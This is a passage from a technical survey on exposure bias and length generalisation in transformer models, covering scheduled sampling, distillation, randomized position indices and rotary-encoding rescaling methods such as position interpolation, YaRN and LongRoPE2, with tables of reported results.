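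This correlation covers six rules in one model, and the causation could run the other way. Greedy search repeated one sentence about a naval blockade over and over. Such text is an unfamiliar context for both the tested model and the expert, so the expert's probabilities there are a poor guide to what a person would write next. Repetition may therefore cause much of the excess instead of resulting from it. The quality scores also don't measure whether the text makes sense. At a temperature of 1.2, which gave the least repetition, the model invented a "Battle of Camp Amish".

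### Self-recovery

He, Zhang and colleagues had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019). They trained a 16-layer transformer on half of WikiText-103 and gave it a 20-token prompt followed by 20 to 60 more tokens, either from the real article or from the model itself. They then scored the next 20 tokens for quality, by overlap with unseen Wikipedia text, and for diversity. Scores after real text were at most 1.01 times those after the model's own text. Most ratios stayed flat as the prefix grew, although the ratio for one diversity score rose from 1.002 to 1.008. Prefixes of 80 and 100 tokens gave similar results.

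Human raters agreed, scoring quality 0.02 to 0.04 points higher after real text than after the model's own output, and consistency with the context 0.11 to 0.13 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5. Neither gap clearly widened with length.

He and colleagues then corrupted the real prefixes. Replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered quality by about 10%, and shuffling the words lowered it by 6% to 10%. The drop in quality was smaller when the model wrote some of its own text after a shuffled prefix before scoring began, and it shrank further the longer the model wrote. They call this self-recovery, and it resembles the return to the right track in Miranda's two-state chain. However, the overlap scores compare the continuation with Wikipedia text in general, so a model that drifts to another subject in good prose still counts as recovered.

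They also argue that log loss should rarely produce a large exposure bias, because a model would have to produce the contexts it handles badly more often than they occur in real text. A model usually handles a context badly because it was rare in training, and the model also learns to produce rare contexts rarely. In the *Paris* example, this argument would imply a probability for *was* nearer 0.1 than 0.2. The argument describes a tendency, so there can be exceptions.

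The two groups' measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. He and colleagues used a second ratio, the model's divergence from a reference model after its own prefix divided by its divergence after a reference prefix. This is close to the excess accumulated error at one position, though with a different divergence. At up to 60 tokens, the ratio was between 1.01 and 1.03, an excess of 1% to 3%. The 39% excess that Arora and colleagues found for ordinary sampling would have been about 5% at 60 tokens if it had grown in proportion to length. He and colleagues mostly sampled from the full distribution and stopped at 100 tokens, so they never tested the long greedy outputs where the excess was largest. Both groups used models that are tiny by current standards, so their percentages are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

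### Exposure bias as a question of generalisation

Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, doubted that exposure bias is a separate problem. Training on correct contexts follows from the chain rule and maximum likelihood, and a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution exactly this way. On this view, the remaining problem is a failure to generalise, judged by a standard other than likelihood that researchers usually leave unstated. Held-out likelihood cannot be that standard because it penalises probability assigned to a good sentence missing from the test set as much as probability assigned to gibberish.

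Schmidt sees the remedies that replace correct tokens in the context as regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. A remedy would then have to beat an ordinary regulariser before anyone could credit it with closing the gap between training and use. The capacity condition is the realizability assumption from the theory. Without it, log loss can select a model whose complete sequences are far from the truth.

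### The metric in distillation

In 2026, the excess accumulated error appears in work on distillation, which trains a small student model to copy the probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher is a natural choice of expert because the aim is to match the teacher rather than human writing.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, distilled models that answer questions about images, from teachers with 7 to 8 billion parameters into students with 1 to 2 billion. With both ordinary fine-tuning and standard distillation, the students' error rate when continuing their own output quickly rose above their rate on reference prefixes, then levelled off at around 30% higher. With a constant excess, total error grows linearly with length, not quadratically as in the worst case.

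The remedy adds one token sampled from the student to the context. At each position in a reference answer, the student samples four candidates for the next token and is trained to match the teacher's predictions of what follows each one. An attention mask keeps the candidates from attending to one another, so one pass handles all four. With this training, the excess stayed between −10% and 10% and was negative early in the output.

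The average score on six benchmarks rose from 64.3 to 66.4, and training time rose from 355 to 504 hours. A rival method that trains on complete answers written by the student models took 962 hours and scored 62.7, below the 65.0 of a plain distillation baseline. Chen and colleagues suggest that the students' answers were often wrong, which made them poor training contexts.

Dhakal and colleagues lowered the excess without training on any student-written text. Their method also matches predictions read from the student's intermediate layers to those read from the teacher's. For a 120-million-parameter student, the average overlap with reference answers rose from 17.2 under standard distillation to 21.1, compared with 21.3 for a method that trains on the student's own output. This fits Schmidt's view, since the student performed better on its own contexts without training on them.

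### Training on the model's own tokens

Bengio and colleagues improved image captioning with scheduled sampling, which mixes the model's own tokens into its training context. Cen, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* that developers of large models did not adopt it because switching between generating and training at every token leaves a large cluster of GPUs mostly idle. The switching is necessary because the model has to generate a token before it can train on the next one.

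Cen and colleagues' first method, batch-scheduled sampling (BASH), generates the mixed contexts in advance. Training pauses while the current model produces a mixed version of each answer, then resumes on these fixed versions, with the ordinary loss on correct text added. As in scheduled sampling, the targets still come from the original answer. To limit the mismatch between targets and contexts, the method takes only about a fifth of the context tokens from the model.

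Reference-answer-based correction (RAC) changes the training target instead. The model writes a complete answer, then rereads it with the correct answer in its prompt and chooses a token again at each position. Training uses only the positions where the two choices differ. In one example, the model calculated three times 160,000 plus 2,000 as 484,000. With the correct answer in its prompt, it chose *2* after *48*, and that became the training target. The procedure resembles DAgger, except that the model with the correct answer in its prompt acts as the expert.

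Cen and colleagues tested both methods on models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and compared them with NEFTune, a regulariser that adds random noise to the vectors of the input tokens.

| Task and score | Ordinary fine-tuning | NEFTune | BASH | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K school maths, % correct | 56.8 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| MATH competition problems, % correct | 13.1 | 12.1 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
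| AlpacaEval 2.0 general questions, % wins over GPT-4 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Summaries, % wins over the human-written one | 27.0 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 28.0 |

The gain on summaries is small, and Cen and colleagues attribute this to the summaries being short, which leaves little to correct. At least one regulariser, NEFTune, did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which partly answers Schmidt's objection. However, on the maths and summary tasks, BASH and RAC trained for one more epoch (a full pass through the data) than the ordinary fine-tuned model, so some of their advantage may come from the extra training.

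Some of the gain disappeared after further training on preferences between answers, as rated by an AI model. The AlpacaEval score was then 14.1% for a model that started from ordinary fine-tuning, 13.9% for one that started from BASH and 15.9% for one that started from RAC. Cen and colleagues did not measure the excess accumulated error. Their evidence for a narrower gap is that the distance between generated and reference answers fell for three of four prompts, but not for a request to write a story.

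### Noise on the context of image models

Some image generators also work token by token, but with each token a list of continuous numbers instead of an entry in a fixed vocabulary. A generated token then almost never exactly matches a training token, so every step adds a small deviation. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such generators in *RAE-AR* on three pretrained vision networks, DINOv2, SigLIP2 and MAE, whose tokens have 768 numbers each. A conventional image encoder in the same study used 16 numbers per token.

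They tried two changes to training. The first is normalisation, which rescales every token to the same mean and variance and makes the next token easier to predict. The second adds random Gaussian noise to the context tokens, so that the model learns to predict from slightly wrong input. The scores below are Fréchet inception distances, which compare the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better.

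| Vision network | Neither | Normalisation only | Noise only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 34.1 | 35.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| MAE | 67.6 | 54.1 | 22.6 | 9.1 |

Normalisation lowered all three networks' training loss, which is computed on correct contexts, but it worsened the images that two of them generated from their own output. Noise alone brought large gains for all three, as one would expect if small deviations in the context had caused most of the loss in image quality.

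But recall fell when Yu and colleagues used both changes, from 0.52 to 0.34 for SigLIP2 and from 0.58 to 0.29 for MAE. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the generator covers. Too much noise also obscures information, and with SigLIP2, quality declined once the noise scale passed 0.3. The best of these models still did worse than the conventional encoder, which scored 3.2.

### Image and text turns in long conversations

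Errors can also pass from one turn of a conversation to the next. *IMUG-Bench* (Meng, Tang et al., 2026) tested eight models from 2025 that both read and generate images, on 3,113 conversations of two to six turns. Another model scored the images against a list of requirements. All eight models' image scores fell as the conversation went on, while their scores on multiple-choice questions showed no consistent trend.

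| Model and type of turn | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Image Mini, images | 94.3 | 84.9 | 79.1 | 78.1 | 77.5 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini, text | 73.8 | 84.8 | 86.1 | 76.0 | 71.2 | 77.2 |
| BAGEL, images | 68.5 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 43.2 | 42.7 | 24.7 |
| BAGEL, text | 47.8 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 46.4 | 44.8 |

Meng and colleagues attribute the decline to exposure bias, since each flawed image becomes part of the context for the next. But later turns are also harder, because each new image has to follow a new instruction and stay consistent with the earlier images. Their benchmark cannot separate the two causes because it has no condition that replaces the model's own context with correct context, as He and colleagues did in their text experiments.

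The remedies that Meng and colleagues tried on BAGEL, an open model, point partly to the harder task as the cause. Asking the model to summarise the request and write a plan before drawing raised its average image score from 54.1 to 65.9. Generating five images and keeping the best raised it only to 58.6, and having the model check and redraw its image raised it to 55.2 at most. These last two methods are meant to keep bad images out of the context, while the plan, which helped most, does not repair the images already there.

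## Experiments on position indices that training seldom reaches

Because renumbering tokens removes almost no information, experiments on position indices can show the effect of unfamiliar input almost by itself.

### Counting updates to a position table

A training sequence changes only the rows of a learned position table that it uses. Suppose sequence lengths are spread evenly from 1 to $L$. Row $j$ gets a gradient only from sequences of at least $j$ tokens, whose share of the total is

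$$\frac{L-j+1}{L}$$

With $L = 512$ and a million sequences, row 1 gets a million gradients, row 257 gets half a million and row 512 gets about 2,000. Counting the training steps that update each row hides much of this imbalance, because each step usually averages over several sequences. With 16 sequences per step, row 257 changes in almost every step and row 512 in 3% of them. Any learned component that occupies only a few indices in training, such as a summary token, can overfit to those indices.

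In a learned position table, rows beyond the longest training sequence get no gradient. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) prove in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* that only weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero at each step, can change such a row. They trained a model with a single attention head to copy the second-to-last token of sequences 8 to 16 tokens long. With a learned table, accuracy was 100% at those lengths and about 7% at longer ones, where guessing gives 5%. With rotary encoding, accuracy was still 83% at 48 tokens.

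Singh and colleagues tried to repair the learned position table at test time by stretching the trained rows over the longer range, reusing the last trained row, or rescaling the indices, but accuracy stayed at chance each time. A two-layer model with a learned table, which had to shift a whole sequence by three places, scored 37% at 48 tokens. It was accurate on the third of positions that training had covered and near chance on the rest.

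### Random Padding

Position-embedding rows that training reaches only sometimes are the more common case in practice. Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding*, studied such rows in extractive question answering, where a model marks the start and end of the answer in a given document. In a pilot, they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained encoder with a 512-row table, on trivia questions with Wikipedia documents. They report that the first row changed in every step and the last in 62.58% of steps. The 62.58% is more likely a share of sequences, since each step used 16 of them and most documents were long enough to fill the window at least once.

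The model's F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 65.4 for answers in the first quarter of the window, 58.5 in the second, 57.4 in the third and 57.0 in the last. Tao and colleagues concede that this comparison is not strictly fair. Most of the drop comes between the first quarter and the second, although every row in the second quarter must have received at least as many updates as the last row, so uneven updates can explain only part of the drop.

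Short inputs normally have all their padding tokens at the end, so the real tokens always occupy the first positions. During training, Random Padding moves a random number of the padding tokens to the front, just after the opening marker, and leaves the question and document intact. At inference, the padding goes back to the end.

In a table of ten rows, a four-token text ordinarily always uses rows 1 to 4 and never the other six. If all seven possible shifts are equally likely, rows 4 to 7 are each used four times in seven, and rows 1 and 10 once in seven. Shifting therefore spreads the updates across the table, though unevenly, and rows 1 to 4 receive fewer than before.

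Tao and colleagues trained BERT on documents cut to a fixed length and tested it on documents of 100 to 800 words. The scores below are for questions whose answers all lie beyond the first 100 tokens.

| Training documents | Ordinary padding | Random Padding |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 39.7 | 43.4 |
| 250 words | 47.4 | 49.1 |
| 400 words | 51.5 | 52.4 |

When training on 100-word documents, Random Padding gained 3.8 points. Training on 400-word documents without it gained 11.8, so the better-trained rows account for at most about a third of the benefit of longer documents. The rest presumably comes from practice at finding answers in longer text. Over all questions, Random Padding with the 100-word training set gained 1.1 points for BERT and 1.4 to 1.5 for RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These gains shrank as the training documents grew longer.

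On a news dataset whose documents nearly always filled the window, the score was 70.96 with ordinary padding and 70.93 with Random Padding. This supports the explanation, because there was almost no padding to move and all the position embeddings already got regular updates. Tao and colleagues also suggest that RoBERTa and ELECTRA have less to gain because they saw 512-token sequences throughout pretraining, while BERT saw 128-token sequences for 90% of its steps. That fits most of their benchmarks, but BERT gained the least of the three when the training documents had 100 words.

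All three models read the whole input at once, in both directions, and generate nothing, so the results concern only the position table, not errors that build up during generation.

### Random indices from a wider range

Random Padding cannot help with positions beyond the end of the table. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, trained models on large indices without using long sequences. For each training batch, their method draws a length $n$ between 1 and $N$, picks $n$ different whole numbers between 1 and a much larger $L$, sorts them and assigns them to the tokens in order. *Paris is in France* might get the indices 212, 780, 1391 and 1906 in one batch and 95, 96, 1210 and 1544 in the next. At test time, the same procedure assigns indices to the longer sequences.

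"Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers" trained on sequences of up to $N = 40$ tokens, sampled their position indices from $L = 2048$ possible values, and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Each index then occurs in about 1% of batches, or about 20,000 times over the two million training steps. With ordinary numbering, index 1 would occur two million times, index 40 about 50,000 times and index 41 never.

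The spacing of the indices still differs between training and testing. Neighbouring tokens are about 50 apart on average in a 40-token sequence and about 4 apart in a 500-token one. At the longest training length, only about 8% of neighbouring pairs have gaps of 4 or less. Training therefore covers the test indices individually, but not 500 closely spaced indices in one sequence.

The 15 test tasks were small algorithmic problems such as reversing a string. The model, an encoder with about 250,000 parameters, predicted all output positions in one pass. The table gives average accuracy over the unseen lengths for the best of 30 training runs (ten random starts at each of three learning rates). "Relative" is an encoding that feeds the distance between two tokens into their attention score.

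| Task | Learned table | Learned table, randomised | RoPE | RoPE, randomised | Relative | Relative, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort symbols (chance 20%) | 25.9 | 99.5 | 30.6 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| Find the symbol missing from a repeated string | 51.0 | 52.7 | 56.5 | 88.7 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Reverse a string | 50.7 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 69.9 | 58.3 | 95.1 |
| Repeat a string | 50.8 | 53.0 | 50.9 | 68.9 | 51.7 | 75.1 |
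| Add binary numbers | 49.8 | 61.7 | 50.4 | 60.2 | 54.3 | 64.5 |
| Check parity | 50.3 | 52.6 | 51.3 | 52.3 | 51.8 | 52.2 |

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy on every task except sorting. Over all 15 tasks, randomising positions raised accuracy by 12.0 points on average. Some of the results look better because they come from the best run. For string reversal with the randomised relative encoding, accuracy averaged 77.1% over random starts, against 95.1% for the best run.

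Two further checks support the explanation that unfamiliar indices caused the failures. Without sorting, accuracy fell to chance on nearly every task, so the model was using the order of the indices and not merely benefiting from noise. Ruoss and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations on strings of 40 and 150 tokens. With ordinary relative encoding, the activations for the longer strings drifted away from those for the shorter ones in the later layers, and accuracy at 150 tokens was 60%. With randomised indices, the two sets of activations overlapped and accuracy was 99%.

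Using position indices familiar from training did little to improve performance on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of some symbol. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that transformers cannot fit even their training data on parity, which suggests that the obstacle is optimisation rather than length.

### Random Float Sampling

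Randomised integers require the developer to choose $L$ above the longest sequence the model will ever meet. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, remove this limit with fractional indices. In training, their method draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each token, sorts the numbers and multiplies them by 1,000. At inference it spaces the indices evenly over the same range:

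$$p_i = 1000 \times \frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\text{tr}}, n_{\text{in}})}$$

Here $n_{\text{tr}}$ is the training length and $n_{\text{in}}$ is the input length. If the training length is 40, an 80-token input gets the indices 6.25, 18.75 and so on up to 993.75, and a four-token input gets 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. The maximum in the denominator keeps short inputs from being spread across the whole range, which would leave gaps of a size that training almost never produced.

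The formula is awkward for generation with a key-value cache because, once the sequence is longer than the training length, each new token changes $n_{\text{in}}$ and therefore every earlier index. For example, going from 80 tokens to 81 changes the first token's index from 6.25 to 6.17. A system with rotary encoding usually stores keys already rotated, so it would have to recompute the cache at each step or fix the final length in advance.

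Shimizu and colleagues trained small decoder-only models to copy a list of words, then tested them on longer lists. With sine and cosine encoding, Random Float Sampling kept accuracy at about 80% on inputs twice the trained length. A model with no position encoding, the strongest approach in an earlier comparison, reached only about 20% at one and a half times the trained length. Random integer indices often did worse than the fractional indices of Random Float Sampling, even at trained lengths. Shimizu and colleagues think models trained with random integers need more training steps.

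Their most informative test changed the distribution of the training indices. All the figures are for copying with rotary encoding at unseen lengths.

| Indices in training | Indices at inference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Evenly spaced | 83.7% |
| Bell-shaped, crowded in the middle | Evenly spaced | 0.0% |
| Bell-shaped, crowded in the middle | Spaced to match the bell shape | 81.9% |

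Accuracy nearly recovers when inference follows the same bell-shaped distribution as training, so the collapse comes from the mismatch between the two, not from the shape itself. It happens even though training and inference draw on much the same range of numbers.

The evidence from ordinary language is weaker. Shimizu and colleagues trained two models of about 100 million parameters on web text and tested them on seven sets of multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, with the context window set to the median length of each set. On the questions that exceeded the window, average accuracy was 34.5% with ordinary indices and 35.8% with Random Float Sampling. Much of the gain came from WinoGrande, a test with two options per question, where accuracy rose from 46.2% to 50.2%. Guessing gives 50%, so this increase is poor evidence of better reasoning over long inputs.

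### Other reasons for failure at long lengths

A model can fail on long inputs even when every index is familiar. One cause is dilution. The attention weights have to add up to one, so every extra token takes a little weight from the token the model needs. In Singh and colleagues' copying task, the weight on the right token in a sequence of $L$ tokens is

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1+(L-1)\,\bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average weight of a wrong token divided by the weight of the right one. If $\bar r = 0.01$, close to the values they fitted, the right token gets 87% of the attention at 16 tokens and 17% at 500. Rotary encoding still points to the correct distance, but the signal weakens. Random indices do not change the number of competing tokens, and Ruoss and colleagues name weaker attention peaks as a cause that their method leaves in place.

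Small errors in attention scores can also grow with position. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies the task of retrieving the token at a designated position, which a transformer can solve in principle. Average accuracy at ten times the training length was 60%. The paper attributes this to two error terms, one growing with the position and one with its square. Changing the model so that the squared term no longer grew with length raised accuracy to 85%.

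In other cases a solution that works at every length exists, but training finds a different one. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) calls this the selection gap. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found an example in decimal addition. They trained autoregressive transformers with 25 million parameters on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best run added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy.

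Their method had four parts. The model wrote the digits in reverse, so that it could carry as a person does on paper. Each digit came with a letter marking its place, so 42 + 39 = 81 became a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 before reversal. The position encoding was FIRE, which uses a small trained network to adjust the attention score between two tokens according to their distance. The fourth part was Ruoss and colleagues' random indices.

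Ten runs that differed only in their initial weights all reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy on the training lengths, but their accuracy on 100-digit numbers varied widely. Changing only the order of the training examples also produced large differences, although some initial weights did well with almost any order. Making the model ten times larger did not noticeably reduce the variation, and stronger regularisation reduced it only slightly. Training loss and in-range accuracy did not indicate which runs would extend to longer numbers.

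Random indices improved the results with FIRE but made them much worse with KerpleLog, an encoding that lowers the attention score as the logarithm of the distance grows. Without the place-marking letters, every encoding failed beyond the trained lengths, and FIRE did poorly even on 40-digit sums. The amount of training length mattered too:

| Longest sum in training | Longest sum the model extended to |
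|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

Fragility also affects how to interpret the other experiments. An average over 10 runs, or the best of 30, estimates what a method can do, but a developer who can afford to train a large model only once may get a different result.

### From small tasks to large models

The synthetic tasks are useful because their answers depend on little besides position, which makes numbering errors easy to detect. In natural text, a model can often find the information it needs by content, regardless of position index. Altabaa and colleagues found that the best position encoding for longer sequences differs from task to task, and that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch. A gain of 40 points on string copying is therefore weak evidence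 of how well a chatbot will read a long document.

Direct tests on larger models have had mixed results. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions about stories of up to 8,000 tokens and tested it on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Some of their methods use YaRN, which rescales the rotary angles to suit longer inputs.

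| Fine-tuning method | Up to 8,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary indices | 95.1 | 92.5 | 90.2 | 63.0 |
| Rescaling | 90.5 | 89.5 | 82.3 | 67.2 |
| Random indices | 82.9 | 84.9 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Random indices and rescaling | 91.4 | 93.8 | 90.2 | 83.9 |

Random indices alone raised accuracy only at the greatest length and lowered it by 12 points at the lengths used in training. Part of this drop may come from a new discrepancy, because the model used rescaled angles at inference but not in training. When training also used rescaling, random indices raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 67.2% to 83.9%. *Shuffle the Context* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related method that shifts the indices of part of each sequence and trains the model to keep its predictions unchanged. The method raised Llama-3-8B's average on a set of 64,000-token tests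 from 57.3 to 69.3.

Familiarity with the test indices cannot fully explain the gain on Qwen2.5-7B. Mehta and colleagues gradually widened the sampling range during training, but on this benchmark it never went beyond 16,000 positions. At 128,000 tokens, even the best model was therefore using indices that fine-tuning had never included. Rescaling brings some of the angles back towards the trained range, and training on varied gaps may also have made the model less dependent on exact distances.

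## Rotary position encoding beyond the trained distances

A model with rotary encoding can fail completely on inputs twice as long as its training sequences, even though position affects its attention scores only through the distance between tokens. YaRN, the rescaling that Mehta and colleagues combined with random indices, is one of several remedies.

### How far each pair turns in training

The $i$-th pair of numbers in a query or key rotates by $\theta_i = b^{-2(i-1)/d}$ radians per position, where $b$ is the base, 10,000 in the original design. A full turn of pair $i$ takes

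$$T_i = \frac{2\pi}{\theta_i} = 2\pi\, b^{2(i-1)/d}$$

tokens. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LongRoPE2*, examined Phi3-mini, a small Microsoft model with 48 pairs ($d = 96$), a base of 10,000 and a training window of 2,048 tokens. For some of its pairs, the formula gives:

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Rotation over 2,048 tokens | Rotation over 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 | 326 turns | 652 turns |
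| 8 | 24 | 85 turns | 170 turns |
| 31 | 1,987 | 1.03 turns | 2.06 turns |
| 32 | 2,407 | 306° | 1.7 turns |
| 40 | 11,173 | 66° | 132° |
| 48 | 51,861 | 14° | 28° |

The first 31 pairs complete at least one turn in training, and the last 17 do not. In LLaMA 2, which has 64 pairs, the same base and a window of 4,096 tokens, 46 pairs complete a turn.

Tokens in a 2,048-token sequence are at most 2,047 positions apart, so during training, pair 48 never rotates a query by more than 14° relative to a key. At a distance of 4,095 the angle is 28°, which never occurs in training. Pairs that rotate faster are safer because their angles repeat.

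A few degrees can matter because training constrains only the sum over all pairs, and only at the distances it covers. Suppose one query and key contribute 100 times the cosine of their angle through pair 48 and −100 times the cosine through pair 47. These contributions nearly cancel in training, adding at most 1.4 to the attention score, but they add 18 at a distance of 8,000. Because softmax exponentiates each score, they multiply the token's weight by at most about 4 in training and by about 66 million at that distance.

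*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by fitting a sum of 64 such terms to random points within the first 2,048 distances. The curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 there but exceeded 8,000 at longer distances. The points were random and did not come from a trained model, so the curve shows only that such growth is possible.

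LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, has a 2,048-token window. On books, its perplexity ($e$ raised to the average log loss) rose from 7.2 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096, about the level of an untrained model. A model in this state cannot answer a question at position 3,000 even if the evidence is at position 2,900. This would be expected if distant tokens with inflated scores take nearly all the attention weight from the nearby ones.

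### Shrinking the indices

As a remedy, Chen and colleagues proposed position interpolation, which multiplies every index by the old window length divided by the new one. Extending a window from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 turns index 8,000 into 2,000 and spaces neighbouring tokens 0.25 apart. Each pair of dimensions then stays within the range of angles it had in training. The fractional distances did not occur in training, but the attention score changes smoothly with distance, so its value at 0.25 cannot differ much from its values at 0 and 1.

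At 8,192 tokens, interpolation alone brought LLaMA 7B's perplexity down to 16.1. Fine-tuning with interpolation for 1,000 steps lowered it to 6.95, below the original model's perplexity at 2,048 tokens. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 8,192-token sequences with ordinary position indices, perplexity was 7.69, and the model could find a five-digit number hidden in filler text over a distance of only 2,560 tokens, up from 2,048. With interpolation, it could do this over the full 8,192 tokens after 200 steps.

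The extension lowers accuracy on short inputs. The first pair of dimensions normally separates neighbouring tokens by 57°, but a fourfold extension reduces this to 14° and a sixteenfold one to under 4°. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a short paragraph, LLaMA 7B scored 76.1% before extension and 73.2%, 69.8% and 64.7% after extension to 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ requires close attention to word order. Scores on the other four benchmarks fell by 1.7 to 5.6 points at the longest extension.

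### Scaling each frequency separately

Interpolation slows every pair equally, although the fast pairs already cover the whole circle and need no help. Later methods divide each $\theta_i$ by its own factor $\lambda_i$. If the new window is $s$ times the old one, then:

- Interpolation uses $\lambda_i = s$ for every pair.
- "NTK-aware" scaling raises the base, which gives $\lambda_i = s^{2(i-1)/(d-2)}$. The first pair keeps its speed and the last slows by the full factor $s$. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of which patterns networks learn easily.
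- YaRN leaves pairs alone if they complete more than 32 turns in training, slows them by $s$ if they complete less than one, and interpolates between the two rules for the rest.

In Phi3-mini, YaRN would leave 13 pairs unchanged, slow 17 by the full factor and slow 18 by a smaller factor. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) argue in *YaRN* that the network can work out absolute positions as well as relative distances from the slow pairs, because a pair that never completes a turn has a different angle for every distance from the first token. YaRN also multiplies all attention scores by $(1 + 0.1\ln s)^2$, which concentrates attention on fewer tokens. For a 64-fold extension, this doubles the scores.

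A fixed $s$ also alters short inputs. Peng and colleagues therefore describe dynamic scaling, which sets $s$ from the current length and leaves inputs within the original window unchanged. Once generation passes that window, $s$ changes with every new token, which causes the same problem with cached keys as Random Float Sampling. One solution Li describes is to store the keys unrotated and rotate them again whenever $s$ changes.

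### Distances that training text rarely uses

Dividing the slow frequencies by exactly $s$ corrects the unfamiliar angles, but they are not the whole problem. When Phi3-mini is extended from 2,048 to 128,000 tokens, a factor of 64 returns every slow pair to its trained range, yet Shang and colleagues found that somewhat larger factors work better. They attribute this to how seldom a model uses long distances in training.

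The imbalance arises partly because a sequence contains fewer token pairs at longer distances. A 2,048-token sequence has 2,047 pairs of neighbouring tokens but only one pair at a distance of 2,047, and only a quarter of its token pairs are more than half a window apart. Text also seldom requires a model to connect words that far apart. The longest distances therefore have little influence on the loss, and for a slowly rotating pair of dimensions, the model effectively learns a narrower range of angles than the window covers in theory.

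Because this effective range has no formula, LongRoPE2 finds the scaling factors by search:

1. It picks a boundary between fast and slow pairs. For Phi3-mini, the candidates run from 19 fast pairs to the theoretical 31.
2. It draws factors between $s$ and $2s$ for the slow pairs and gives the fast pairs smaller ones by raising the base.
3. It applies the factors to the model and measures perplexity on 128,000-token texts built from ten books, counting only the tokens of an answer placed at the very start.
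4. It keeps the best candidates, changes them at random and repeats.

Each pair's factor must be at least as large as that of any faster pair. This constraint makes the fast pairs, which distinguish neighbouring tokens, change least. Scoring only the answer tokens matters because most words in a book can be predicted from nearby text. When Shang and colleagues searched with perplexity over all tokens, LLaMA3-8B scored 78.7 instead of 82.0 at 128,000 tokens on RULER, a set of 13 synthetic long-context tasks.

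The search put the boundary at 25 pairs for Phi3-mini, instead of the theoretical 31, and at 30 for LLaMA3-8B, instead of 35. Phi3-mini's 26th pair makes a full turn every 761 tokens, or 2.7 turns in the training window, yet it still fell among the pairs classed as insufficiently trained. Moving YaRN's boundary to the one found by the search raised its RULER score for LLaMA3-8B at 128,000 tokens from 49.4 to 71.5. This supports the hypothesis only indirectly, since Shang and colleagues did not measure which distances the models use. Any theory that the slow pairs should turn even more slowly would predict the same improvement.

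After the search, LongRoPE2 fine-tunes the model on 10 billion tokens, using the original frequencies for short documents and the rescaled ones for long documents. A mask stops attention between short documents that are packed together. At inference, the software uses the original frequencies if the input fits the original window. If the text grows past that window during generation, its cached keys would therefore need to be rotated again, as in dynamic scaling.

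Shang and colleagues extended both models to 128,000 tokens with each method. LongRoPE, the predecessor of LongRoPE2, uses ordinary perplexity in its search. The version of "NTK" used here raises the base further than the formula above does.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B, RULER at 128,000 tokens | LLaMA3-8B, short benchmarks | Phi3-mini, RULER at 128,000 tokens | Phi3-mini, short benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
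| Original model | – | 56.5 | – | 63.2 |
| YaRN | 49.4 | 52.1 | 39.4 | 53.6 |
| NTK | 73.2 | 54.0 | 49.4 | 57.3 |
| LongRoPE | 73.4 | 54.6 | 53.7 | 58.5 |
| LongRoPE2 | 82.0 | 55.7 | 58.8 | 61.7 |

The short-context scores are averages over five benchmarks, and the losses on arithmetic are larger than the average losses. On GSM8K, Phi3-mini scored 78.5 before context extension, 73.6 with LongRoPE2 and 57.4 with YaRN.

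LongRoPE2's advantage on short inputs seems to come mostly from keeping the original frequencies. Without the mixed training, Phi3-mini scored 64.7 on GSM8K, slightly below its 67.2 with LongRoPE. At 128,000 tokens, the mixed training added only about two to three points, so the searched factors account for most of the gain over LongRoPE on LLaMA3-8B at that length.

### Training on longer text

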